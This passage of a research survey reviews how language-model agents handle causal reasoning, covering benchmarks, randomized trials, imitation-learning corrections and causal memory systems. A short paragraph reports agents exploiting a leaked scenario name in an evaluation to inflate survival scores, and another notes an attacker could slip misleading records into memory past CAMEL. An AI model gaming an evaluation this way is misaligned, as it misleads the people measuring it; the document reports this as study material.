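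The agents' explanations were worse than their designs. Three language models graded the reports, and only 5% to 7% of sessions earned credit for causal reasoning. Even agents with high survival rates rarely identified why their design worked. In about a tenth of 504 sessions on the antenna scenarios, the agent also abandoned a good design, trying a suitably weak antenna but then submitting a much stronger one.

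More reasoning did not clearly help, since GPT-5.5 scored 66.8% at its normal setting and 65.4% at its highest. But average survival rose from 63.8% to 72.5% when Chen and colleagues gave agents a balanced sample instead of survivors only. This comparison is the clearest sign that the biased records misled the agents, because much of the remaining gap could come from chance. In a batch of 20 drones, a survival rate of 70% has a margin of error of about 20 points. Even an agent that used its whole budget of 200 drones to compare two designs, with 100 drones each, could reliably detect only differences of about 18 points or more. The study compares the agents with random designs and other simple rules, but not with a competent statistician who has the same budget.

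An accident during the study showed how much a hint about the causal structure might help. The game's interface revealed the scenario's internal name, such as "deployment_zone_trap_env_shift", and some agents found it. Survival in those runs was 18.5 points higher on average than after the researchers removed the name. GLM-5.1 reached 94% survival with the leak, more than the best design should allow, so the agents may have exploited more than the name.

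### Newer models with freedom to experiment

None of the models in CausalGame belongs to the newest generation. *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, October 2026) reports results for newer ones. In its main test, the output of a system such as a greenhouse or data center has dropped. The agent can adjust about 25 controls and has 15 experiments to find a fix, each on a fresh batch of 400 units. The controls have realistic names, but the researchers assigned their causal roles at random, so the agent has to test what each one does. An answer counts only if the fix recovers at least 90% of the possible improvement and the agent gives an acceptable account of the causes.

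GPT-6 Astra met this standard in 43% of cases, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and all the open-weight models did so in less than 4%. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the fix alone worked, for seven of the nine types of problem.

| Type of problem | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A confounded signal looks like a cause | 61 | 61 | 53 |
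| The records have been filtered | 56 | 50 | 58 |
| Confounding reverses an effect's apparent direction | 56 | 39 | 38 |
| A control improves the reading but not the real outcome | 78 | 72 | 72 |
| Two controls work mainly in combination | 61 | 50 | 3 |
| Two separate causes need separate fixes | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| A treatment helps one subgroup and harms another | 6 | 0 | 0 |

The figures for the two GPT models come from only six systems of each type, with three runs on each. Still, these agents often found a working fix despite confounded or filtered records, which is better than CausalGame's results would suggest. They had the most trouble when a repair needed several parts. Across all nine types, GPT-6 Astra's fixes worked about 53% of the time, so roughly four in five of its working fixes came with an acceptable causal account. That looks far better than the near-zero credit in CausalGame,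 but agents in ACED have to identify specific items, such as which signals are misleading, while those in CausalGame are graded on a free-form report.

ACED also included ready-made causal questions, such as whether changing one named variable affects another. Claude Opus 5.5 answered 98% of these correctly and Gemini 3.1 Pro 96%, although Gemini almost never managed a repair. GPT-6 Astra, the best at repairs, answered only 62% correctly. Answering a causal question and deciding which one to ask therefore seem to be partly separate skills. The experiment traces support this. Most open models tried an effective control on its own in fewer than half the cases, but agents that tried a working fix almost always recommended it.

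Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Discovery Bench*, also find that the agents' main weakness is how they choose experiments. The agents had to find which variables directly affect an outcome, with a budget for observations and experiments. The variables had random names, so the agents could not rely on remembered facts.

An indirect cause also changes the outcome, which makes it hard to tell from a direct one. Suppose advertising brings visitors to a website, and visitors buy things. Raising the advertising budget raises sales, but this doesn't show that advertising affects sales directly. To find out, one has to change the budget while holding the number of visitors fixed, which Liu and colleagues call a controlled experiment. When they gave a mid-range model data from such experiments, it found the right causes in 14 of 15 systems, compared with 9 when it had the same amount of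 data from uncontrolled experiments.

Left to themselves, agents rarely ran controlled experiments. In systems with simple linear effects, they ran none except at the largest budget, where 15% of episodes included one. Across 13 models, 94% of the traceable errors in these systems arose before the agent had made any comparison that could isolate the effect. In more complicated, nonlinear systems, agents with the largest budget ran a controlled experiment in 53% of episodes. In those systems, 85% of traceable errors arose before any such comparison.

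Because these systems have no hidden variables, the direct causes can sometimes be identified from observations alone, with a suitable statistical adjustment. Among linear episodes with stored observations, 80% already contained enough data for this, but the agents did not carry out the analysis. An agent can therefore fail at a causal task that could be solved from passive data, for reasons unrelated to Pearl's hierarchy.

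### Stating a rule without testing it

An agent can reach a goal without discovering that its explanation is wrong. In *Guessing Without Momentum*, Aioanei, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) studied a small version of the model Qwen3.8 in ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player has to discover. In one game, the player must make a key match a goal before entering the goal. Stepping on a tile marked with a plus turns the key. In one recorded play, the model stepped on the tile, concluded that it had collected the plus, and went to the goal, which opened. The model could not learn from this success whether it had turned the key or collected the plus, because the goal would have opened under either explanation. It corrected its mistake only later.

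Stepping on the tile again would have shown that it was still there. People turned the key a second time before entering the goal in 9 of 18 recordings, while the model did so in one of four comparable plays. These numbers are small, and a player may have other reasons to go back. Lange and Kording describe a similar tendency in young children, who played more with a toy when they were less sure how it worked.

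Telling the model to check its evidence did not help it find facts it had missed, but stating the missed fact usually improved its next move. Aioanei and colleagues also fine-tuned the model. It then checked its rules far more often but completed fewer levels of unfamiliar games within the same time limits, so the extra checks did not make up for the time they took.

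## Testing actions instead of only observing them

Choosing between a restart and a rollback by coin toss removes confounding by severity and by every other factor, including those nobody has thought of. According to *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, 2015), this was the statistician R. A. Fisher's main reason for assigning treatments at random.

### The size and cost of a trial

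Suppose a company wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference between the true rates of 55% and 78%, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm. The usual approximation for the number of incidents per action is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\bigl[0.55 \times 0.45 + 0.78 \times 0.22\bigr]}{(0.78 - 0.55)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times 0.419}{0.0529} \approx 62.$$

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. A variant of the formula that pools the two rates gives 65, so the company needs roughly 60 to 70 incidents per action to answer a question that it could not answer with a million incidents from the original log.

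Choosing by coin toss during the trial fixes 66.5% of incidents, compared with 73.3% for the original agent, which means about 9 more failures over 130 incidents. If the company then always rolls back, its fix rate will be 4.7 percentage points higher than the original agent's, which makes up for the extra failures after about 190 incidents.

Getting a separate answer for each kind of incident can take far fewer trials or far more. In severe incidents, where the rates are 20% and 60%, 20 trials per action are enough. In mild ones, where the rates are 90% and 96%, the same formula gives 280 trials per action.

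The result is an average for the current mix of incidents, so it needs reweighting if the mix changes. It also does not correct an imitator's mistakes about cues.

### Recording the probability of each choice

The agent doesn't have to use a fair coin. It can favor the action it expects to work, provided that it sometimes takes the other one and logs the probability of each choice. Let $a_i$ be the action in incident $i$, $p_i$ the probability with which the agent chose it, and $y_i$ 1 for a fix and 0 for a failure. The estimated success rate of always taking action $a$ is then

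$$\hat V(a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i:\,a_i = a} \frac{y_i}{p_i}.$$

Earlier, the same weighting gave the correct 55% for restarting, but it needed each incident's severity to estimate the probability of each action. If the agent logs those probabilities itself, the calculation doesn't need severity. Multiplying each term by the probability that a new rule would have taken the same action gives an estimate for that rule, so one log can be used to test many rules that nobody has run.

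This makes the estimate less precise. In the log of 1,000 incidents, each successful restart in a severe incident counts as ten, so one more or one fewer moves the estimate by a percentage point. The margin of error for restarting is about 6.8 points, compared with 5.5 under the same formula if a fair coin decided whether to restart.

Language models that sample their output assign a probability to every action, but it is awkward to use because the same command can be worded many ways and, if the model reasons first, one action may end up with nearly all the probability. It is probably simpler for the surrounding program to get a preferred action from the model, then draw an action at random itself and store the probability.

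Old logs without probabilities can still provide starting estimates for a trial. *Combining Offline Causal Inference and Online Bandit Learning for Data Driven Decision* (2020) first estimates each action's value from weighted logs, then continues with live trials. In simulations, this worked better than live trials alone when the logged estimates had little or no bias, but worse when the bias was larger.

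### Acting against an inclination

Random assignment can also discard useful information. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl imagine a casino with two slot machines that detect whether a player is drunk and adjust the odds. Without the player knowing it, which machine they lean towards depends on whether they are drunk and whether the machines' lights are blinking. The four situations below are equally common.

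| Situation | Player leans towards | Machine 1 pays out | Machine 2 pays out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sober, lights steady | Machine 1 | 10% | 50% |
| Sober, lights blinking | Machine 2 | 50% | 10% |
| Drunk, lights steady | Machine 2 | 40% | 20% |
| Drunk, lights blinking | Machine 1 | 20% | 40% |

Players who follow their inclination win 15% of the time on either machine. The law requires a win rate of at least 30%, so inspectors test the machines by assigning players to them at random, and players win exactly 30% of the time on each. Neither the casino's records nor the inspectors' trial gives any reason to prefer one machine. But a player who always picks the machine they are not inclined to play wins 45% of the time.

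With two actions, one can calculate this without observing drunkenness or lights. Half of the players the inspectors assign to machine 1 would have chosen it anyway, and those players win 15% of the time. The overall win rate for players assigned to machine 1 is 30%, so if the other half win at rate $q$, then $0.30 = 0.5 \times 0.15 + 0.5\,q$, which gives $q = 0.45$.

This algebra is not enough when there are more actions. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl propose stopping an agent just before it acts, recording the action it was inclined to take, and then choosing its action at random. The experimenter keeps separate success rates for each inclination. In simulations of 1,000 plays, a standard trial-and-error algorithm that ignored inclinations won about 150 fewer times than a player who knew everything. An algorithm that used the inclination as an input won 11 fewer times, and one that also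 started from the records of natural play won about 1 fewer.

The same method could help with the incident log after the software update that left rollbacks fixing only 10% of severe incidents. A supervising program can observe what the original agent is about to do, even though it can't observe severity.

| Original agent is about to | Restart instead fixes | Rollback instead fixes |
| --- | --- | --- |
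| Restart (mostly mild incidents) | 83% | 87.4% |
| Roll back (mostly severe incidents) | 27% | 18.6% |

Reversing every decision fixes 57.2% of incidents. Always restarting fixes 55%, and even a program that could see severity would fix only 58%.

An inclination is useful only if it reflects something that the final decision-maker can't see. A model's own inclination usually follows from its prompt, so it gives the model little new information. An engineer's inclination may reflect something that isn't in the prompt, such as a phone call.

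Overruling people can be impossible or unethical. *Compliance-Aware Bandits* (2016) raises this objection for doctors and patients, and suggests learning from who follows advice instead. For example, if rich patients always take a treatment and poor patients take it only when it is prescribed, compliance records partly reveal the hidden difference in wealth. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, an overview by Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), treats overruling people as a tradeoff between getting the best result and respecting the decision-maker's autonomy.

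### Asking the expert about the agent's own situations

Correcting an imitator that has learned the wrong cue requires a different kind of new data. The training episodes for the model that restarts the web service every evening include few evening database failures. Once the model is running, it will encounter one, and an engineer can then say what to do.

DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, collects such answers systematically. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced it in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) and tested it on a racing game and Super Mario Bros. It works as follows:

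1. Train a model on the expert's episodes.
2. Run new episodes in which the expert chooses each action with probability $\beta$ and the model chooses it otherwise.
3. In every situation that comes up, record what the expert would do, even if the model acted.
4. Add these answers to the training data, retrain the model on everything, lower $\beta$ and repeat.

This removes the growing mismatch between training and use. It also corrects the agent's reliance on a misleading cue if the cue and the real reason for the expert's action no longer always appear together in the new situations. It does not show whether the expert's action is effective, and it can't supply a fact that only the expert knows.

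In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) used a 30-billion-parameter coding model as the expert for two smaller models. On the software bugs of SWE-bench Verified, the 4-billion-parameter student solved 27.3% and the 8-billion-parameter one 29.8%. The best alternative, on-policy distillation, scored 23.4% and 26.2%. It also trains students on situations they reach themselves, so the gain probably comes from something else. Li and colleagues point to the expert's turns, which stop a weak student from getting hopelessly stuck early.

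In a simpler arrangement, the student starts each attempt and the expert finishes it. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) uses this method, after finding that as an attempt goes on, students drift further from the situations the expert encounters.

The main limitation is the expert's time, because an engineer can't label every step of thousands of attempts, as a model can. Guo and colleagues compared three ways to use two hours of human work on a robot that plugs connectors into sockets. The original model succeeded in 10% of 30 trials. Retraining it on the operator's corrections, as in a human version of DAgger, raised this to 20%, while their small correction network raised it to 53.3%. A reinforcement-learning method reached 3.3%.

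### Searching for the cues the expert used

DAgger retrains the model until the wrong cue stops being useful. de Haan and colleagues try to identify the cue and remove it. They describe each situation by $n$ features and write a candidate causal graph as a list $G$ of $n$ zeros and ones, with a 1 for every feature that influences the expert. A single network learns to imitate the expert under all $2^n$ graphs:

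$$\pi_G(X) = f\bigl([X \odot G,\ G]\bigr).$$

The product $X \odot G$ sets the excluded features to zero. Training draws a new $G$ at random each time, so the trained network can drive with the brake light, the pedestrian, or any other combination of features hidden.

The algorithm then has to choose a graph, and it can do so by either of two methods. With *expert queries*, it collects situations in which the different versions of the network disagree most, asks the expert about those, and favors the graphs that fit the answers. With *policy execution*, it needs only the total reward of each episode:

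1. Pick a graph, run the network with it for one episode and record the reward.
2. Fit a linear regression that predicts the reward from which features the graph included. This gives each feature a weight $w_k$.
3. Pick the next graph with probability proportional to $\exp(\sum_k w_k G_k)$, and repeat.
4. At the end, keep the features with positive weights.

If the car fails to stop whenever the network relies on the brake light, the regression gives the light a negative weight. Using regression avoids testing every graph, which would be impractical in Pong, where 30 features allow about a billion graphs.

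On the two control tasks, policy execution found the correct graph within tens of episodes. On the one-legged robot, a competing method needed about 1,500 episodes to do as well. Expert queries also identified the right features on both tasks. To earn similar rewards, DAgger needed hundreds of queries on one task and tens of thousands on the other. On the Atari games, policy execution performed as well in Pong and UpNDown as if the misleading symbol had been absent, and it also helped in Enduro. Expert queries didn't work on these games, perhaps because agreement with the expert is a poor measure of how well a policy scores.

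The search requires features that each represent one thing. When de Haan and colleagues scrambled the inputs of the MountainCar task so that every feature mixed several quantities, the reward fell from −137 to −145 with policy execution and from −140 to −165 with queries. A prompt divides into parts such as the task, the history and the latest observation, so a developer could hide each part in the same way, but hiding one misleading detail inside an error log would be harder.

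### Randomizing where an episode starts

*Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that needs control over how episodes begin, but no rewards or extra answers from the expert. The method sets the starting conditions at random and records what the expert does. It keeps a feature if some starting condition correlates with both that feature and the expert's next few actions, because the feature might then be a real cue. It hides all other features from the imitator.

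The method tests features only at the start of an episode because later almost everything shares a common cause. At the start, an irrelevant indicator should be unrelated to the conditions the experimenter has just set. With unlimited data, the method never hides a feature the expert uses, though it may keep some irrelevant ones. The proof assumes that the expert follows the same rule throughout and ignores features unrelated to the true state of the system.

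The experiments used a cart that balances a pole and a two-jointed arm, each with a colored marker showing the previous action. Hiding the features that the test rejected worked far better than plain imitation. On the cart, it worked almost as well as covering the marker by hand, but on the arm it still fell short, probably because the features were not cleanly separated.

For the web service, a team could inject overloads and database faults into a test copy at random hours and record how engineers respond. The hour would then no longer predict the type of fault, and a model that relied on the hour would get half its training examples wrong. This requires a realistic test copy and the engineers' time.

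### Learning from the agent's own attempts

Reinforcement learning can work without an expert. The agent attempts tasks, and training makes the actions that led to higher rewards more likely. The agent chose those actions from what it could see, so no demonstrator's private knowledge distorts the comparison. It could therefore learn to roll back every time, which is the rule an imitator misses.

It does not reliably teach the agent to pay attention to its task. The table shows how often Qwen3-4B repeated the recorded action after Liu and colleagues swapped the task.

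| Environment | Before training | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ALFWorld | 1.4% | 21.1% | 12.6% |
| ScienceWorld | 0.5% | 10.2% | 2.6% |
| WebShop | 10.0% | 8.6% | 34.8% |

Reinforcement learning did less damage than fine-tuning in two environments and much more in the third, although the two kinds of training differed in length. It probably did damage because the history in each practice attempt came from an agent pursuing the same task, so continuing from that history was usually right and was seldom penalized. Liu and colleagues added copies of failed responses, paired them with a similar but different task, and trained the model to make those less likely too. This raised success on unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks from 46.7% to 59.4%. It also lowered the error rate in all three environments, but not to its starting level in any of them.

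Many environments also provide no reliable reward. A website may accept a form without showing whether every field was correct. In *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) therefore train agents on what their actions do, without scoring the results. At each step of an expert's episode, the agent proposes a few alternative actions, tries them and records what happens. The researchers use these records in two ways. One method trains the model to predict the result of each action before it learns to imitate the expert. The other has the model compare the results and explain why the expert's action was better, then trains it on the explanation together with that action. If the expert clicked on a $15 blue shirt and the agent tried a $30 red one, the explanation might mention that the red shirt exceeds the $20 budget.

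The table gives success rates in percent for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Benchmark | Imitation only | Predicting results | Explaining the comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ALFWorld | 80.5 | 85.9 | 85.2 |
| ALFWorld, unfamiliar conditions | 63.3 | 78.1 | 72.7 |
| ScienceWorld | 54.7 | 57.0 | 68.0 |
| TravelPlanner | 17.2 | 25.0 | 32.2 |
| WebShop | 47.3 | 58.6 | 58.2 |
| WebArena-Lite | 4.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

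A control provides the best evidence that the results of trying alternative actions matter. When the model explained the expert's actions without trying any alternatives, its success rate fell to 74.2% on ALFWorld and 25.0% on WebShop, well below plain imitation. Reinforcement learning also reached higher final performance when it started from models trained with early experience.

The comparisons provide the overlap that expert records usually lack, because both actions start from the same situation. But they show only the next step, and a restart and a rollback may look equally good a minute later. The explanations also depend on the assumption that the expert was right. Zhang and colleagues found that the explanations helped less when there were many alternatives per step, some of which would also have succeeded. The researchers did not test whether the agents had stopped relying on misleading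 cues, and higher success rates alone don't show that they had.

### When a trial does harm or misleads

Some actions, such as deleting a database or making a payment, are too dangerous to assign at random because they may be impossible to undo. Even in the incident example, each random restart in a severe incident lowers the chance of a fix by 40 percentage points on average, so the 20 needed for a trial would leave about 8 more severe incidents unresolved. A company could restrict the trial to mild incidents, but it would then learn nothing about severe ones.

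A simulator avoids this harm only if it responds as the real system would. Suppose developers build one by fitting a model to the original log, which omits severity. In that simulator, restarts fix 83% of incidents and rollbacks fix 63.6%. An agent could explore it at random for a million rounds and still learn to restart every time, which would fix 55% of incidents on the real servers. Even an accurate simulator may not let an agent return to the same situation for a second try, which early experience requires.

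An agent's own exploration can also be biased. The alternatives in early experience come from the agent's current habits, so an action it never proposes stays untested. An agent can also give up too soon. If it abandons rollbacks whenever the first two fail, it will abandon the better action about 5% of the time ($0.22^2$), with a success rate of zero in its memory. If it tries rollbacks only when an incident looks safe, the action again depends on severity, so the results are confounded even though they came from experiments.

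## Changing what memory stores and retrieves

When an agent can't experiment, its developers can change what it records and which records it reads. These changes don't affect the agent's actions, so they produce no evidence about actions it never tried. At best, they help the agent use the evidence it already has or ignore records that don't apply.

### CAMEL

*The Trap of Trajectory* also proposes a correction for the misleading patterns it inserts into agents' memories. The method, CAMEL, treats each entry's vector as a sum of content specific to the entry and context that it shares with other entries from the same step. A step here is a stretch of an episode in which the task, place and current goal stay the same, such as the time an agent spends at one countertop. CAMEL subtracts the average of the entries already written in that step:

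$$\tilde h_m = h_m - \mu^{(s)}, \qquad \mu^{(s)} \leftarrow \mu^{(s)} + \frac{1}{n+1}\bigl(h_m - \mu^{(s)}\bigr)$$

Here $h_m$ is the original vector of entry $m$, $\tilde h_m$ is the vector stored in memory, and $\mu^{(s)}$ is the average of the $n$ earlier entries in step $s$. Both $n$ and the average start at zero.

Suppose a vector has only two numbers, the first for the incident's severity and the second for the type of fault. During a severe incident, the agent writes two entries, (8, 1) and (8, 5). The agent stores the first unchanged because there is no average to subtract yet. The second becomes (8, 5) − (8, 1) = (0, 4). In a mild incident, the entries (2, 1) and (2, 5) become (2, 1) and (0, 4). The second entries from the two incidents are now identical because the subtraction removed severity from both.

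CAMEL also changes the storage rule. It stores an entry, whether or not the episode succeeded, unless the entry's vector points in exactly the same direction as an existing entry's. This avoids the false correlations that appear when a memory keeps only successes. In the example, however, CAMEL would discard the second entry from the mild incident as a duplicate. Real vectors rarely match exactly, so in practice CAMEL stores almost everything.

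When the agent searches its memory, CAMEL reorders the results. It first looks for directions $v_1, \ldots, v_L$ along which the vectors differ much more between steps than within them, and it treats these directions as non-causal. It then computes

$$\sigma(m) = \operatorname{median}_{\ell}\,\bigl|\langle v_\ell, \tilde h_m \rangle\bigr|$$

for each retrieved entry and puts those with the lowest values first. The product $\langle v_\ell, \tilde h_m \rangle$ measures how far the entry extends in direction $v_\ell$, and therefore how much its similarity score would change if the query moved that way. A low value is supposed to mean that the entry's rank doesn't depend on non-causal features.

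Because CAMEL uses the median, it can miss entries it is meant to demote. An entry with values of 0, 0 and 9 in three non-causal directions has a median of 0, so it ranks ahead of an entry with values of 1, 1 and 1. CAMEL also reorders the retrieved entries without removing any, so an agent that reads them all still sees the misleading ones.

### Whether subtraction removes a confounder

In the microwave example, the task category affects both which episodes the search returns and which action is right. Removing the category from the stored vectors weakens its influence on the search, so CAMEL could plausibly break the correlation between the returned episodes and the right action.

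In the server log, by contrast, severity influenced both which action the agent took and whether it worked before anything entered memory. Subtracting severity from the vectors doesn't change the stored text or the recorded results. It only stops the search from distinguishing severe incidents from mild ones, so half the retrieved episodes would be mild, and restarts would again appear to work 83% of the time and rollbacks 64%. Back-door adjustment instead requires a search that matches incidents on severity.

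CAMEL can therefore discard context that the agent needs. It treats a feature as non-causal if the feature stays the same throughout an incident but differs between incidents. Severity fits this pattern, yet it determines how well each remedy works. The user's goal also fits, as does the name of the monitoring tool that wrote the alert. CAMEL cannot distinguish severity and the user's goal, which the agent needs, from the tool's name, which is irrelevant.

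CAMEL can remove only the traces, if any, that an unrecorded confounder left in the text. For example, well-tuned agents might share a writing style, and the subtraction could remove that style from the vectors, but the text would still describe a spiral search followed by success.

### CAMEL's reported results

The table shows the reported results on ALFWorld with Llama 4, before and after adding CAMEL. The last three columns show how often the agent followed each kind of inserted pattern. All figures are percentages.

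| Memory system | Accuracy on clean tasks | Recorded confounder | Unrecorded confounder | Collider |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A-Mem | 58.4 → 66.0 | 31.7 → 12.7 | 48.3 → 29.0 | 24.9 → 6.5 |
| Mem0 | 59.8 → 67.4 | 36.4 → 17.4 | 53.9 → 34.6 | 29.7 → 11.3 |
| G-Memory | 83.4 → 91.0 | 41.9 → 22.9 | 57.6 → 38.3 | 34.2 → 15.8 |
| AriGraph | 71.6 → 83.2 | 46.2 → 27.2 | 61.8 → 42.5 | 38.7 → 20.3 |

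These would be large improvements, but the numbers are hard to believe. In all four rows, reliance on recorded confounders falls by exactly 19.0 points, on unrecorded confounders by 19.3, and on colliders by 18.4. The 19.3-point drop recurs in all 48 combinations of three language models, four memory systems and four sets of tasks. Many of the figures have standard deviations of several points, so separate measurements would almost never agree this closely. *The Trap of Trajectory* also gives the standard deviation of G-Memory's 91.0% as 8.7 in one table and 1.4 in another. Until someone explains or reproduces these results, they are weak evidence that CAMEL works.

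Some of CAMEL's limits come from its design, regardless of these numbers. When a step has only one entry, CAMEL has nothing to subtract, so an attacker can evade the first stage by placing one version of a misleading record in each step. But CAMEL takes little compute, because it needs only vector arithmetic and no further calls to the language model.

### Testing a memory by leaving it out

Another approach is to check what a memory does to the agent's answer. Srivastava (2026), in *Causal Intervention-Based Memory Selection for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, calls this Causal Memory Intervention. For each candidate memory $m$, the model answers the question without any memory, then with $m$, then with an altered version of $m$. A program scores the three answers against the correct one, which gives

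$$\text{utility}(m) = s_{\text{with}} - s_{\text{no}}, \qquad \text{stability}(m) = s_{\text{with}} - s_{\text{altered}}.$$

The agent uses the memory if its utility is above zero and its stability is at least zero.

The second condition is meant to exclude memories that help only because of their exact wording, but the formula doesn't do this. For example, an answer might score 0.5 without the memory, 0.9 with it and 0.5 with the altered version. The altered version gives no benefit, yet the stability is 0.4 and the memory passes.

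Srivastava tested Causal Memory Intervention on 87 questions about long conversations. The memories included 89 useful entries, 348 irrelevant ones and 54 invented ones that were plausible but misleading. The method selected none of the misleading entries, and GPT-4.1 answered 71 questions well enough to count as successes. With ordinary vector search, which selected nearly all of the misleading entries, the model still succeeded on 68. GPT-4.1 evidently ignored most of the misleading entries even when they were retrieved. This fits Srivastava's finding that a misleading memory lowered the score by only 0.03 on average, while a useful one raised it by 0.31.

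The method also used information that a working agent would lack. It scored candidate memories against the correct answers and relied on labels that marked some memories as harmful. Srivastava acknowledges that a deployed version would have to predict those labels.

Even a perfect version would measure the memory's effect on the model, not the recorded action's effect on the world. Suppose a memory describes a restart that brought a service back, and reading it makes the agent restart the server. The comparison would show that the memory caused this choice, but whether the choice counts as correct depends on the answer key. If the key comes from the original log, where restarts succeed more often than rollbacks, the memory gets a positive utility even though rolling back is the better action.

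### Memories that the search never returns

A similar test removes a memory from the store instead of from the prompt. Behnam and Wang (2026) point out in *Causal Memory Policy* that this test measures zero utility for any memory the search never returns, however useful it might be, because the prompt is the same with or without it. This is a failure of overlap in the use of memories rather than the choice of actions. On LongMemEval, a benchmark of questions about long chat histories, the search never returned 61 of the 113 memories needed for the answers.

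Their remedy is to reserve some of the prompt's six places for memories drawn at random with known probabilities. They then estimate each memory's effect by comparing answers with and without it, averaged over many prompts. Guessing would rank a needed memory above an unneeded one 50% of the time. The estimates did so 54% of the time when the researchers randomly removed memories from the store, and 66% of the time when they randomly added memories to the prompt.

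This design works only for memories in the pool it draws from. In the experiments, the researchers made sure the pool contained the needed memories, but three practical ways of choosing a pool missed almost all of them. A memory's usefulness for one question also barely predicted its usefulness for the next, so Behnam and Wang don't recommend using their estimates to decide which memories to delete.

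### Rewriting a memory for the current case

An accurate and relevant memory can still mislead an agent. In *MemAdapter*, Ning, Meng and colleagues (2026) selected test questions whose retrieved memories were accurate and relevant, and found that adding those memories lowered accuracy from 96.0% to 77.3%. They mainly studied agents that defer to a user's earlier opinions, not how agents learn what actions achieve, but their result suggests that filtering out false memories isn't enough.

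*MemHarness* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) has the agent adapt each memory before acting on it. Each memory contains short advice and a description of the situation it came from. The agent retrieves three memories, compares their situations with the current one, and either writes new advice for the current situation or rejects the memories and relies on its own reasoning.

For example, one memory contains advice to look on the counters after finding no mug in the drawers. The agent follows this advice if the current drawer is empty, but rejects it and takes the mug if there is one in the drawer. MATE uses a fixed list to rewrite outdated commands in old episodes, whereas MemHarness has to learn when and how to adapt a memory. Wu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to do this by reinforcement learning, mostly rewarding it for completing tasks. Its memory came from both successful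 and failed attempts.

The agent completed 85.2% of tasks on ALFWorld and 75.6% on WebShop, compared with 76.4% and 66.1% for the same model after reinforcement learning without memory. The trained agent kept most of this gain when tested with its memory switched off, completing 83.0% and 73.6%. Learning to judge and rewrite memories may have made it better at the tasks themselves.

It is uncertain whether rewriting memories at test time helps. In a test with unfamiliar room layouts, the agent completed 85.9% of tasks (121 of 140) with rewritten memories, 82.4% (117) with unchanged memories and 83.0% (118) with none. The results without memory are identical for familiar and unfamiliar layouts in all six task categories, so Wu and colleagues may have used one set of results for both tests.

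Wu and colleagues also tested whether recording the original situation with each memory helps. Without it, success fell from 85.2% to 80.0% on ALFWorld and from 75.6% to 73.0% on WebShop. When they attached the situation from another, randomly chosen memory, ALFWorld success fell only to 84.3%. If the agent needed the correct situation to adapt the advice, one would expect a wrong one to do more harm. They attribute the small drop to the agent, which detected the mismatch and rejected more memories (13.3% instead of 8.7%).

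A more direct test showed that the agent was only modestly sensitive to the situation. A language model slightly edited 1,000 ALFWorld situations so that the retrieved memory no longer applied. The agent's rejection rate rose from 0.6% to 6.4%, but it still passed along 37.3% of the memories unchanged.

For the server log, this approach would help only if the stored situation included the severity or something that reflects it. If the stored and current situations were both described only as "service down", the agent would find no mismatch. MemHarness also periodically deletes advice if the attempts that used it had a low success rate. If the agent mostly asks for a piece of advice when a task is hard, that rate will understate how useful the advice is.

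### Accumulating causal claims

*CauProphet* (Wu and Lu, 2026) describes an agent that carries causal claims from one task to the next instead of relying on past episodes. Its memory is a graph of factors and their proposed effects, with written explanations. Each relationship is stored with the conditions and time scale under which it should hold and the evidence for and against it. For a new task, the agent selects the relationships that seem to apply and combines them with current observations. If several explanations fit, a separate program works out which combinations are consistent and suggests observations that would tell them apart.

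The agent updates its confidence in a relationship $r$ by adding up the evidence:

$$\log\frac{p_r}{1 - p_r} = h_r + \sum_i \epsilon_i\,w_i.$$

Here $p_r$ is the probability that the relationship holds, $h_r$ reflects the agent's initial confidence, and $w_i$ is the weight of claim $i$. The sign $\epsilon_i$ is +1 if claim $i$ supports the relationship and −1 if the claim contradicts it.

The formula is valid only if each claim is a separate piece of evidence, so it fails if all the claims share a bias. Suppose five companies keep logs like the one in the server example, which don't record severity, and the agent concludes from each log that restarting works better than rolling back. If each claim has a weight of 1, the agent's confidence rises from 50% to 99.3%, even though all five claims are wrong for the same reason. The agent can use statistical tools to adjust for confounders such as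 severity, but only if the logs record them.

Wu and Lu mostly tested whether causal memory improves the agent's predictions. In one test, the agent wrote formulas to rank stocks by their next-day returns, and learned how each formula had done before the next period began. The average correlation between its rankings and the actual ones was 25.4% higher than for an agent with ordinary text notes. When both kinds of agent repeated a search five times on the same historical data, the score of the agent with causal memory rose from 4.21 to 4.82, while the one with text notes chose the same formula every time and stayed at 4.19.

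Agents also forecast news events as reports came in. In forecasts made before the outcomes were known, CauProphet's top answer was right 28.6% of the time, compared with 21.3% for a baseline agent. There were only 24 questions, so the difference amounts to fewer than two questions.

Better predictions don't require causal knowledge, since trading volume can predict a stock's return without affecting it. A third test is more relevant because it used three simulations whose causal effects the researchers knew. Wu and Lu report that CauProphet estimated those effects with the lowest average error of the systems they compared. But CauProphet worked from fixed datasets, so the test evaluates its methods of analysis more than the knowledge it accumulates across tasks.

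### What a useful record contains

Causal inference suggests a less elaborate remedy, which is to record the information that an adjustment needs. An entry for one server incident could contain:

- the alert and any other information the agent had before it acted
- the action it took and why
- the other actions it considered, and whether each was possible
- the result, whether or not the action worked

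If the original log had included severity, anyone could have used back-door adjustment to get the correct success rates, provided the severity was accurate. Suppose a reviewer adds severity later and mislabels some incidents at random. Adjusting for those labels gives the following estimates.

| Severity in the log | Restart | Rollback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All labels correct | 55% | 78% |
| 5% of labels wrong | 66% | 72% |
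| 10% of labels wrong | 72% | 69% |
| Not recorded | 83% | 64% |

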